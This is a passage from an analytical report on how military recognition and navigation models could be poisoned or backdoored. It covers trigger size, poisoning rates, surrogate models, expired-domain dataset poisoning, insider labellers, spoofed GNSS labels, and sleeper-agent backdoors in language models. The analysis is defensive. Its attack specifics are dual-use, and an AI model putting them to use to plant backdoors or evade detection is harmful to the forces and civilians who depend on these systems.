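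A backdoor might behave this way because clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the training loss on them doesn't directly penalise the association learned from the poisoned examples. A million more pictures of unmarked tanks would not directly train the model to unlearn what a chequered square means. With plain label flipping, however, every correctly labelled tank counteracts the tanks labelled "truck", so the share of false labels should matter a great deal. If the TNO attack worked mostly through false labels, it would have needed a large share for this reason, and a real backdoor might not.

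Souly and colleagues studied only simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish or switching from English to German, and say that complex ones may require more poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the safety training that normally follows.

### From text to images

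A painted square looks different at every distance and angle and in every light, while a trigger phrase is always the same string of characters, so a model probably needs more examples to learn the square. The detectors on drones are also much smaller than language models and may learn less from each example. But developers usually train image models on the same pictures many times. In the TNO experiment, the model trained on each poisoned picture 30 times.

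That experiment also shows that 250 poisoned examples are not always enough. A 20 per cent poisoning rate on MilCivVeh means at most 291 pictures, and somewhat fewer once the researchers had set some aside for testing. That is about as many as had been enough for a language model with 13 billion weights, but here the attack had a success rate of 10 per cent at best. A fixed number might still be enough for detectors, but it would have to be higher for this attack.

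Image classifiers can be much easier to poison. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The attacks aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen test picture. When that picture showed a dog, altering 250 training pictures (0.5 per cent of the set) succeeded 96 per cent of the time against easy targets and 74 per cent against hard ones. With only 50 altered pictures, the success rates were 66 and 26 per cent.

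They also attacked a model trained on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes. Altering 50 of them, or 0.05 per cent, gave success rates between 25 and 94 per cent, depending on the target, the false class and the method. The attack was not obviously less effective than in the earlier test, where 50 pictures made up twice the share of the training data. This hints that the number of altered pictures matters rather than their share, but only weakly, because the two tests used different models and different numbers of classes.

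Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the training data, the model's design and the exact picture the model would later classify. They note that the attack succeeds far less often when the attacker must use a surrogate model. An enemy cannot know in advance the exact frame a drone will record, which is why it would use a trigger. Xu and colleagues did not study such backdoors. Their results refute the idea that poisoning an image model always requires altering a large share of its training data, but do not show that 250 pictures would plant a usable backdoor in a military detector.

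### Some targets are harder than others

Xu and colleagues mainly argue that average success rates are misleading. They altered 1 per cent of the training set to try to make a model misclassify each of 100 pictures of aeroplanes as each of the nine other classes. They tried each of these 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 79 per cent, but 59 per cent of the attacks worked every time and 17 per cent worked less than 40 per cent of the time.

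They found that a defender can often identify the hard targets without carrying out an attack. Their measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), records how consistently clean models classify a picture x during training. The defender trains the model M times from different random starting points, for N epochs each time, and checks after every epoch whether the model's answer f matches the true label y:

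EPA = (1/MN) Σ Σ 1[f_{m,n}(x) = y], summed over m = 1 to M and n = 1 to N.

The term in brackets is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For CIFAR-10, M was 100 and N was 40, so each picture's score was an average of 4,000 answers. Attacks on the highest-scoring aeroplanes succeeded 47 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the lowest-scoring ones.

Ordinary error might explain some of that gap, since pictures that clean models often misclassify need little poison. But a similar gap appeared when the researchers tried to make models classify aeroplanes as birds, even though they chose only lower-scoring pictures that the fully trained clean model classified correctly with more than 98 per cent confidence. Attacks on those pictures succeeded 91 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for the highest-scoring pictures.

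If this holds for military pictures, a half-hidden tank would be an easier target for poisoning than one in the open. Poisoning would then help an attacker most where camouflage has already lowered the model's confidence, which supports Conti's advice to combine the two.

A defender with little data may not be able to use the measure. It did not reliably predict difficulty on TinyImageNet, and Xu and colleagues attribute this largely to the dataset having only 500 pictures per class. MilCivVeh averages about 485.

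### Satellite and radar images

Trigger size matters even more in satellite images. In the sharpest commercial ones, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground. At that scale, the smallest square in the TNO experiment would be three metres wide, nearly the width of a tank, and the 50-pixel square would be 15 metres wide. A tank could not carry the larger square on its turret, but an army might paint it on a roof or lay it out beside a parked vehicle.

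Radar makes it easier to produce a conspicuous mark. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radar echoes and works at night. Zhang and colleagues studied its vulnerability to corner reflectors, which are cheap, portable metal shapes that strongly reflect radar. A reflector one foot wide can appear bright enough to obscure nearby objects. They trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar scenes, and it scored 57 out of 100. When they added simulated reflectors to the centres of the vehicles, the score fell to 32. Reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect.

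This was an evasion attack, so it does not show how many poisoned radar images a backdoor would take, but it does suggest that a small object could serve as a radar trigger. Zhang and colleagues restored the score to 56 by retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors. An army that did this with images from the field would be training on scenes that its enemy had arranged, and a labeller working for the enemy could mislabel those images so that the detector learned to associate the reflector with the wrong label.

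### What the numbers mean for small and large datasets

It matters little for a dataset as small as MilCivVeh whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned images or on their number, but it matters a great deal for a collection of five million frames, about the size of Ukraine's.

| Amount of poison | In 1,456 pictures | In 5 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 437 pictures | 1.5 million pictures |
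| 250 pictures | 17 per cent | 0.005 per cent |

One person with a labelling account could alter 437 pictures, but altering 1.5 million would require control of much of the labelling operation or of the software that processes the images. Size therefore protects a big dataset well if attacks always need a share as large as 30 per cent. It gives no protection if 250 pictures are enough, and a bigger collection may then be easier to poison because it usually draws on more sources.

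The poisoning rate also affects the chance of finding the poison. Suppose an inspector checks pictures at random and recognises every poisoned one on sight. At a 30 per cent poisoning rate, checking nine pictures gives a better than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 250 poisoned pictures among five million, the inspector would have to check about 60,000 for the same chance. The sceptics' argument that people will notice the poison is therefore strong for heavy poisoning but weak for a small fixed number of poisoned pictures.

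Current evidence supports the sceptics on crude attacks against detectors, but it does not support the general claim that poisoning requires a large share of the data. An army with millions of frames would be unwise to treat TNO's 30 per cent as a safety margin.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pictures or on their share of the dataset by training the same detector on vehicle datasets of 1,500, 15,000 and 150,000 pictures from the same source. They would poison each dataset once with 250 pictures and, separately, with 1 per cent of the total (15, 150 and 1,500 pictures). If success depends on the number, the 250 pictures should work about equally well in all three datasets, while the 1 per cent attack should work better as the dataset grows. If it depends on the share, the 250 pictures should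 work less well as the dataset grows, while the 1 per cent attack should stay about as effective.

For each poisoned detector, the researchers would also train a second one on the same false labels but without the trigger. They would test both on the same vehicles, with and without the trigger, and count only the extra errors it causes. The trigger should be a real painted or printed mark, filmed by a drone at several heights, because RAND's patterns worked much better in computer tests than on a real Jeep. Repeating the training from different random starting points would show how much of the result was due to chance, and repeating the whole test with a larger detector would show whether model size matters.

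The main obstacle to the experiment is a lack of suitable data. Liezenga and colleagues say that judging the risk requires large, representative military datasets, and suggest that datasets with physical patches would help to show whether poisoning is a realistic threat to detectors. Armed forces could run the experiment on their own archives. University researchers could start with civilian vehicles. That would show whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters, but not how well the trigger would work on a battlefield.

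## How stolen, leaked and public data let poison in

An attacker has to get the poisoned pictures into the training set, whether the attack takes 250 of them or 30 per cent of an archive. This requires write access, the ability to add pictures, alter them or change their labels. Many of the incidents that raise alarm about military data are thefts, which require only read access. A stranger who controls a web page may have write access to a public dataset without knowing who will train on the pictures.

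### What a thief learns

An enemy who obtains a labelled image archive can learn about the model trained on it. The images' resolution and viewing angles show which sensors the model will use, and the list of labels shows which vehicles it can tell apart. The labelling rules might show whether labellers mark a tank that is half hidden by a building. Classes with few examples show where the model is probably weak. The enemy could use all of this without poisoning anything, for instance by parking tanks under the kinds of cover that rarely appear in the archive.

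A stolen copy of the training data is useful to a poisoner mainly for training a surrogate model. The attacker can then carry out in private the trial and error that the TNO researchers thought would give an attacker away. The attacker could also run Xu and colleagues' test for hard targets, which needs only the data and computing time, and then choose easy targets.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024), a paper on commercial AI in military use, points out that outsiders can also extract training data from a model's answers alone, or use those answers to train a copy of the model. This is a bigger danger for a commercial model that anyone can query than for one inside a drone, which an enemy would first have to capture.

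An attacker can also build a substitute from public sources. The Chinese company MizarVision publishes satellite pictures of American forces and uses AI to identify the equipment in them. According to Defence Industry Europe's *MizarVision publishes AI-processed satellite imagery of U.S. military assets*, analysts believe the company combines commercial imagery with the tracking signals that aircraft and ships broadcast, though the data's origin remains unclear. A surrogate trained on such pictures would probably resemble the real model less than one trained on a stolen archive.

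### Does poison carry over from a surrogate?

A surrogate is useful to an attacker only if poison designed on it also works on the real model, and this seems to depend on the kind of attack. Xu and colleagues' clean-label attacks succeed much less often when designed on a surrogate, probably because the altered pictures are fitted to one model's internal measurements, which differ from another model's. Hershkovitz reports that indiscriminate poisoning, which only has to make a model worse, tends to work across models of different designs.

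The evidence on backdoors is more mixed. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents worked in language models of every size they tried, without being fitted to any of them. For images, the TNO results allow a rough check, because they cover the same nine squares on two detectors. At a 40 per cent poisoning rate, an attacker who tuned the trigger on YOLOv3 while the defender trained YOLOv10 would have chosen the 50-pixel square, although 35 pixels worked best on YOLOv10. Even the worst size succeeded 37 per cent of the time on YOLOv10, so the wrong choice would have lowered the success rate by at most 12 percentage points. At a 30 per cent poisoning rate, it could have lowered it by up to 22. However, much of this success probably came from the false labels, so the comparison is weak evidence about triggers themselves.

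Crude poison designed on a surrogate model carries over fairly well to the real one but is easier to notice, while subtle poison needs a surrogate very close to the real model. Stolen data help an attacker build such a surrogate, especially if the defender fine-tunes a well-known public model that the attacker can also download.

### When a theft becomes a way in

A thief can poison training data without write access to it by altering a stolen dataset and releasing it for developers to use. Developers who are short of military images might want such a leak. Jeong and Noh, of South Korea's Defense Agency for Technology and Quality, write in *A Survey of Object-Detection Datasets Applied to Defense Environments* that classification rules severely hinder progress by restricting access to military imagery, and that developers have tried civilian datasets instead. Secrecy protects the official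 archive but pushes some developers towards data that nobody has vetted. Hershkovitz warns that a compromised data broker could sell altered data to many customers at once, and that attackers upload models under names almost identical to trusted ones. An altered military archive could spread in the same ways, though no example appears to be public.

A break-in also leaves the owner unsure whether the intruders changed anything. In November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. Its story, carried by The Straits Times as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), said the breach could endanger tactical, personnel and logistics data. Reuters could not establish how far the hackers had got or whether they had stolen anything. One of its sources said they had reached the control plane, the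 software that administers the platform, according to Inquisitr's *Hackers breach US Air Force's Cloud One platform, Reuters reports* (2026).

An anonymous source gave the Associated Press a milder account, calling the breach a minor nuisance that affected no mission-critical or classified systems. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), dates the intrusion to early 2026, whereas Reuters' sources said it was discovered in about the past month. If both are right, the breach went unnoticed for months.

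Nothing in these accounts suggests that the hackers reached training data. But intruders who control a platform may be able to change files as well as copy them. If Cloud One held a training archive, the archive's owners would have to check every picture and label, unless they had kept hashes somewhere the intruders could not reach.

### Thefts on the public record

The best-known leaks of military data consist mostly of documents. In 2018 the security company Recorded Future found a hacker trying to sell papers about the MQ-9 Reaper drone. The hacker also had a maintenance manual for the M1 Abrams tank and a training course for tank platoons. Detrick (2018) reported that the hacker had exploited a two-year-old security flaw that the Air Force knew about. The hacker had probably entered a captain's computer, and one of the stolen files was that captain's certificate for completing cybersecurity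 training.

This case also includes the closest thing to a theft of training images. According to SC Magazine, the hacker admitted to watching footage from border cameras and an MQ-1 Predator drone. The footage was raw video, and there is no sign that it was labeled or that the hacker could alter it.

A researcher from the security firm UpGuard found about 100 gigabytes of data on a public Amazon server with no password. It included files about Red Disk, a US military intelligence system. Fortune (2017) reported that nobody knew how many people had downloaded the data. In another case, hackers offered to sell files from the missile maker MBDA and showed BBC reporters papers marked "NATO Secret". Fortune (2022) reported that MBDA insisted the stolen information was neither classified nor sensitive.

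UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, described the largest alleged theft, 10 petabytes of data from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which Chinese military contractors use for virtual testing. Samples of the data reportedly include radar test results, which might help someone build a surrogate for a radar recognition model. They also reportedly include user credentials, and a working password could let a thief alter the files.

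None of these reports describes the theft of a labelled military training set, and no such theft appears to be public.

### Public datasets that strangers could change

An attacker can poison some public datasets without a break-in. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten large image datasets. Because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, their publishers released only a list of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloaded the pictures from the original sites.

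Some of those sites' domain names had since expired. Anyone who bought one could choose the pictures later users received, but the captions would stay the same. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different pictures at the same address. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in six of the datasets.

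| Dataset | Pictures listed | Minimum share for $1,000 | Approximate number of pictures | Hashes of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 | Only a weaker kind that an attacker can fool |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 | Added after the warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,400 | Added after the warning |
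| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 | Added after the warning |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 | Already present, but most download tools ignored them |

The researchers bought several of the expired domains, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M and trained a model on the altered dataset. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60 per cent of the time, although the replaced pictures made up only 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. As in Xu and colleagues' tests, however, the attacker knew in advance which picture the model would see.

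Carlini and colleagues found a different weakness in Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove malicious edits quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which preserve any malicious edits present when they are taken. The snapshot schedule was predictable, so an attacker could have timed edits to be included. The researchers estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5 per cent of English articles. They tested this only on past records, without editing anything, and added that editing limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker below that figure. Hershkovitz repeats the estimate without this caveat and lists the work among "real-world" cases. The weakness matters for language models, but not for systems such as vehicle detectors, which do not train on encyclopedia articles.

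Some of these gaps have since closed. Six datasets began publishing hashes of their images, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download program behind about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

Strict hash checking also loses data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many sites had probably just resized or recompressed the rest. A developer who is short of pictures may well skip the check.

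Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia snapshot its articles in random order or hold each snapshot back for review. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report a fix. The NSA guidance of May 2025 still called both kinds of poisoning viable threats, though it relied on the 2023 prices and estimates.

### Commercial models in military use

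Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, may be too risky for military intelligence and targeting. Their main concern is traceability, because military and safety-critical engineering requires a record of everything that went into a system so that someone can check it for tampering. The makers of commercial models cannot provide a complete record because they collect data from across the web and rely on many people to sort it, write examples and rate answers, and any of those people could plant a backdoor.

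Khlaaf and colleagues therefore suggest that armed forces may need to separate their models from commercial ones. They cite the US Navy's chief information officer, who called commercial models "not recommended for operational use cases".

They give less evidence about poisoning than this conclusion suggests. They warn of "sleeper agents" in commercial models, meaning hidden behaviour that appears later, but the example they cite is a repository on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They also write that attackers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models. This claim seems to be about inputs crafted to manipulate finished models, which is a form of evasion, so it does not show that poison transfers.

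The NSA guidance takes a more permissive view, accepting outside models if their developers give assurances about the data and certify that the models contained no known compromised material. These conditions would discourage carelessness, but a developer could honestly certify a model containing undetected poison. The guidance describes filtering large datasets as a best-effort task.

A more practical objection is that separate military models would need a lot of military data, which few armed forces have. Khlaaf and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build such models without commercial sources. They also accept that military models would still make mistakes and could reveal their training data. Separation looks most feasible for narrow recognition models, which could start from a smaller, well-documented set of pictures. It would be much harder for language models, which need vast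 amounts of text. Both kinds would still depend on labellers and engineers whom an enemy might recruit.

### Labellers and insiders

Labellers have write access because their job is to add labels. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25 to 35 per cent of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. He infers that a model could go significantly wrong if just 3 to 5 per cent of labellers worked together to mislead it. The inference is loose, because the research doesn't separate careless answers from sabotage, and a vetted contractor's employees differ from anonymous online workers.

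Having several people label each picture helps, but the protection is limited in a large archive. If 5 per cent of labellers work for the enemy and three labellers chosen at random vote on each picture, the enemy's labellers would hold a majority on about 0.7 per cent of the pictures. In a collection of five million, that is about 36,000 pictures, far more than the 250 examples that were enough to poison a model in some experiments.

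Other insiders can do more than change labels. Hershkovitz distinguishes aggrieved employees, who tend to cause obvious damage, from those recruited by a foreign service to plant subtle faults. A recruited engineer can read and alter the data, and may know which checks it will face. The engineer could also leave the stored pictures intact and tamper with the software that crops and resizes them, which would change what the model learns.

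Hershkovitz also counts AI agents as insiders. Organisations are starting to give them continuous access to internal data, and an attacker who took control of one could change or filter the data it collected without help from a disloyal employee.

### Scenes staged for the camera

An enemy can also influence training data by arranging what a camera sees. In the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, decoy guns fooled finished targeting systems. If an army archived footage of such decoys and labelled them as real guns, it would train its next model on false labels. The attacker would not need access to the army's computers, and the labellers would be making an honest mistake. A hash or digital signature would not reveal the problem, because the recording would be genuine.

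Deception of this kind already troubles analysts who rely on public sources. Khlaaf and colleagues list military deception and misinformation campaigns among the reasons public material is less useful on the battlefield, and note that companies are selling AI that writes targeting reports from it. They focus on finished systems, however, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether staged scenes can poison a recognition model.

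Staging has limits, because the enemy cannot choose which recordings the developers keep, and a labeller who recognises a decoy may label it correctly, which would make the next model better at spotting decoys. Staging seems most likely to work over a long period in a place where one side films the other every day. An army could, for example, put the same distinctive mark on all its supply trucks for a year and then paint it on its tanks. A model trained on that year's footage might have learned to associate the mark with trucks, even though every label was correct.

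### What the lack of a known case shows

No confirmed poisoning of a military model appears to be public, but one could have happened without the public hearing of it. The victim might never notice, and an army that did notice would have good reason to keep quiet, as would the attacker.

If each poisoning operation had an independent 5 per cent chance of becoming public, ten operations would all stay secret about 60 per cent of the time, so the lack of public cases is poor evidence that nobody has tried. A hundred would all stay secret less than 1 per cent of the time, so on these invented numbers the lack of cases counts against poisoning already being routine. A lower chance of disclosure would weaken even that conclusion. The lack of cases is not evidence of hidden successes either, since it would also occur if nobody had tried.

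Carlini and colleagues searched for signs of poisoning by looking for domains that had changed hands and then served different pictures. In CC-3M, for which they had the original pictures, they found one such domain, which was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found at least 175 million altered pictures, too many to inspect, so they checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes. None looked malicious, though a small attack could have escaped that sample. An army that had kept trustworthy originals could compare them with its current training archive in the same way. This would reveal later alterations, but not false labels or staged scenes that were there from the start.

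## Poisoning models that navigate

Navigation models are especially exposed to labels that were false from the start, because no person enters or checks most of the labels. The label on a navigation image is usually a position, usually from a satellite receiver. An enemy who sends the receiver false signals can put false positions into a training set without breaking into a computer. The harm depends on how the drone or missile navigates and how much of that process is learned.

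### Finding a position without satellites

A jammer drowns out satellite signals with noise. A spoofer sends counterfeit signals, so that the receiver calculates a wrong position.

A drone that has lost its satellite signal can find its position by comparing its camera view with stored satellite images. *View Distribution Alignment with Progressive Adversarial Learning for UAV Visual Geo-Localization* (2024) describes this as a search in which the model finds the stored image most like the drone's picture and uses that image's coordinates as the position. Height, viewing angle and season change how a place looks, so the model has to learn which differences to ignore. It is trained on pairs of pictures, one from a drone and one from a satellite, that are supposed to show the same place.

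Cruise missiles such as the American Tomahawk can match terrain heights instead. The missile subtracts its height above the ground, measured by radar, from its altitude, which gives the height of the ground itself. After n measurements it looks for the starting point p whose stored heights fit best:

p* = arg min over p of Σ (h_i − H(p + x_i))², summed from i = 1 to n.

Here h_i is a measured ground height, x_i is how far the missile had travelled when that height was measured, and H is the stored height map. This basic version involves no learning, so it has no training data to poison.

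A drone can also estimate its motion by tracking how the ground shifts between video frames. Small errors add up, so *UAV Pose Estimation using Cross-view Geolocalization with Satellite Imagery* (2018) combines this method with satellite matching to correct them. Some motion-tracking methods use only geometry, while others learn from videos labeled with the camera's true motion.

A learned policy turns camera images directly into steering commands. It learns from demonstrations or practice in a simulator, so the simulator's scenery and physics count as training data too. *OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a billion weights, trained on about 70,000 flight paths, none of them from real flights. The model runs on a computer aboard a commercial drone and succeeded in 53 per cent of real-world navigation tests.

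### Corrupting the map instead of the model

Changing a stored map is not strictly data poisoning, because the model uses the map in flight and does not learn from it, but the result can be just as bad. A sound model trained on clean data will give a false position if the map is false, and inspecting the model or its training set will not reveal why.

If someone shifts the whole height map 200 metres east, the best-fitting p in the terrain formula also moves 200 metres east. The sum of squared differences stays exactly the same, so the missile cannot detect the shift. The attack works when the target's coordinates come from another source. If planners read them off the same shifted map, the two errors cancel and the missile may still hit its target.

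*Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) acknowledges that it would make sense for an attacker with access to the stored reference images to alter them, but sets this attack aside because operators would probably make the images read-only. That assumption is reasonable for the copy on a drone, but less so for the master copy, which somebody has to update whenever the landscape changes.

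Attackers can also tamper with the data used to build maps. *PatchPoison* (2026) describes adding a small chequered patch to sets of photographs from which software builds three-dimensional scenes. The patch makes the software miscalculate where the cameras were, which distorts the scene. Self-driving companies merge maps from many cars, and *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that one flawed upload could mislead every vehicle that relies on the merged map. However, that paper tested a roadside attack against finished models, so its warning about uploads is still a prediction.

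### When the satellite receiver supplies the label

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied false positions in training data for drones in *PAUL*. Several of them work at China's National University of Defense Technology. To make a training pair, developers cut out the satellite image for the coordinates a drone recorded. If the coordinates are wrong, the image shows a neighbouring place. The researchers list electromagnetic interference among the causes, so an army that jams receivers to stop drones may also corrupt its enemy's training data by accident.

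The researchers trained a standard matching model with 30 per cent of its pairs misaligned, then tested it on areas it had not seen. The share of searches whose first result was correct fell from 33.2 to 24.6 per cent on real pictures from China, and from 55.2 to 46.3 per cent on computer-generated scenes. The bad labels made fine matching worse but hardly changed the average distance between the first result and the drone's true position, which was about 1.45 kilometres for the real pictures and 500 metres for the generated ones.

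That is mildly reassuring about accidents but less so about attacks, because Li and colleagues chose the misaligned pairs by how much the two images overlapped and did not test misalignment that was always in the same direction.

Suppose a developer trains a model on data from 100 flights, and during 20 of them a spoofer shifted every recorded position 200 metres east. All 20 passed over the same port, which only five other flights covered. The poisoning rate is 20 per cent overall but 80 per cent for the port.

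If each satellite image covers a square 300 metres wide, the false image shares only a third of its area with the correct one. The effect is easier to calculate for a model that outputs coordinates directly. If training minimises the squared error, the model's best answer for any place is the average of its labels, so over the port it will be 0.8 × 200, or 160 metres, too far east. If the 20 flights had been spread evenly over the whole area, the error would be 40 metres everywhere. If training minimises the plain distance instead, the best answer is the position that most of the labels give, so the model will be out by the full 200 metres at the port and correct elsewhere.

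An ordinary test would not catch this, because test pictures held back from the same flights have the same false positions. A model that located the port correctly would be marked wrong four times out of five.

### Checks on a 200-metre offset

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which a computer can use to work out how far the drone has moved. Dasgupta, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based GNSS Spoofing Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, used such readings, with a car's speed and steering angle, to predict the distance between one satellite fix and the next. A large mismatch suggests spoofing. If both fixes, p₁ and p₂, are shifted by the same offset d, it cancels out, because (p₂ + d) − (p₁ + d) = p₂ − p₁, so the check can detect an offset only as it is introduced. A jump of 200 metres in one second would be obvious, since it implies an extra 720 kilometres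 an hour. A spoofer who introduced the same error over 20 minutes would add only 17 centimetres a second, which cheap inertial sensors could easily miss.

*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) adds a front camera to this kind of check. The method checks for false turns, positions that freeze while the car is moving, and positions that drift while it is parked. A steady offset produces none of these, because it shifts the whole recorded route without changing its shape.

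Surveyed landmarks are much better suited to the problem. If surveyors have measured the position of the end of a pier, one clear picture of it is enough to show that the position recorded with the picture is 200 metres out. The survey must not depend on the same spoofed signals. The method is little use over open sea or unbroken forest.

A developer can compare overlapping flights with each other without a survey. In the example, the 25 flights over the port make 300 pairs, and in 100 of those pairs the two flights place the same crane 200 metres apart. The developer would know that something was wrong, but a majority vote would choose the false position, because 20 of the 25 flights agree on it. If the spoofer had affected all 25 flights, no pair would disagree and the comparison would not reveal the error.

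| Check | Offset present from take-off | Sudden jump in flight | Slow drift to 200 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors | Only if the crew knows the exact launch point | Yes | Only if the sensors are very accurate |
| Surveyed landmarks | Yes | Yes, in pictures taken after the jump | Yes, once the error is large enough to measure |
| Overlapping flights | Yes, if some flights are clean | Yes, if some flights are clean | Yes, if some flights are clean |

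A second source of position data would also help. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) compares satellite fixes with positions from mobile and Wi-Fi networks, and counts any fix more than 10 metres from the true position as an attack. An offset of 200 metres would stand out, but a drone near a front line may have no trustworthy network available. A signed flight record would not show whether the position was true, because the signature would cover the false position along with the picture.

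### Experiments on recorded traffic and in simulators

There is less evidence on poisoning navigation models than on poisoning recognition models, and least on the methods that drones and missiles would use in place of satellite navigation. No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor in a model that locates a drone from its camera view. The nearest is probably *6DAttack* (2025), on models that estimate an object's position and orientation. Its authors knew of no earlier backdoor research on that task. Even attacks on already trained models have had little attention. According to *ReLATE* (2026), most tests of matching drone images to satellite images assume clean images.

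Most of the figures come from self-driving cars, especially models that predict where nearby vehicles will go. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, poisoned 5 per cent of two public collections of recorded traffic. The trigger was an unusual movement by another car. They counted attacks as successful if they made the prediction at least a metre worse than a clean model's, and attacks succeeded 74 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the measure of error.

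Unlike the clean-label attacks on image classifiers, this subtle poison worked well on target models that differed from the surrogates used to design it. Stealing half the training data was nearly as useful as stealing all of it, with the success rate against one model falling from 91 to 86 per cent.

In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) used a trigger that a driver could perform, braking in a particular position near the target car. With 5 per cent of the data poisoned, the trigger raised average prediction error from 3.5 to 6.7 metres. Braking in a random position worked badly even with 30 per cent of the data poisoned, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary traffic, probably because cars brake all the time.

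Defenders can also check traffic data for paths that leave the road, a check that photographs do not allow. When the attackers made the model predict a false right turn, many of the poisoned paths left the road, and the share of off-road paths rose from 5 to 9 per cent at a 10 per cent poisoning rate. Attacks that made the model predict false braking produced no similar increase.

Neither team tested a car on a road. They also did not try poisoning rates below 5 per cent, about 1,600 examples in the smaller collection, so their results cannot show whether a small fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough.

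*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes a clean-label attack on learned policies. The attacker picks demonstrations in which the expert already did what the attacker wants, such as turning left, and adds a mark to the images. Every recorded action is still correct, but the policy may learn to turn left whenever it sees the mark. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes backdoors planted by replacing only 5 of 500 demonstrations, though for robots that handle objects rather than navigate.

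The simulator itself may be the source of the poisoning. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), a simulated car learned to wait for other traffic at a junction. When the trigger was present, it began to stop, then drove on and crashed. A developer who trains entirely in simulation, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids spoofed satellite positions but has to trust whoever wrote the simulator.

*Bait and Switch* (2020) proposes poisoning self-driving models by changing the places where cars collect their training data, so that the models learn to rely on objects the attacker put there.

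### Experiments on real vehicles

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, came closest to a road test of ordinary data poisoning. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones, one upright and one fallen, in a set position beside the lane. They altered between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training pictures and gave them false lane markings. On test pictures with the cones, 20 poisoned examples turned the predicted direction by 16 to 25 degrees, depending on the model, while clean models were off by about 3 degrees at most. Using 100 poisoned pictures instead of 20 made a modest difference.

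Twenty pictures is far fewer than the TNO researchers needed to mislead their vehicle detector. Road scenes look fairly similar, which may make an unusual pair of cones easier for the model to learn, but nobody has tested that explanation.

Han and colleagues then tried the attack on a Baidu self-driving car and a small unmanned ground vehicle. The ground vehicle mistook a right turn for a left one and hit roadside trees. These drives show that the attack can work outdoors, but the paper's main text gives only examples from them and no success rate.

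Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested a backdoor on a real robot, the small wheeled TurtleBot3. They trained its policy in a simulator, poisoning 5 per cent of the training steps, and then put a printed patch on the floor of a real room. The patch activated the backdoor 83.5 per cent of the time. Without the patch, the robot reached its goal in 89.1 per cent of trials, compared with 91.1 per cent for a clean policy.

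Three earlier methods succeeded only 21 to 57 per cent of the time on the same robot. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its laser scanner, whose readings changed from run to run and which the attacker could not control. A patch that always looked the same succeeded 43.4 per cent of the time, so they trained the policy to respond to a family of patches. This suggests that a second sensor outside the attacker's control makes a backdoor less reliable, though it does not prevent one.

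The attack also needs more access than the researchers imply. They assume an attacker who can alter only a small part of the data, but their method adds a training step with its own loss function, which requires control of the training program.

The evidence is stronger for attacks on finished navigation systems. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that false laser signals caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres on real ground vehicles with all three positioning methods tested. It remains unclear whether the patch attack on TurtleBot3 would work on aircraft. That robot had a top speed of 22 centimetres a second and worked indoors, where a patch on the floor fills much of the view. A drone would pass over a patch much faster and from much higher up. The best onboard policies still fail in nearly half of their real flights, so investigators would have trouble telling a backdoor from an ordinary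 failure.

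## Proving where training data came from

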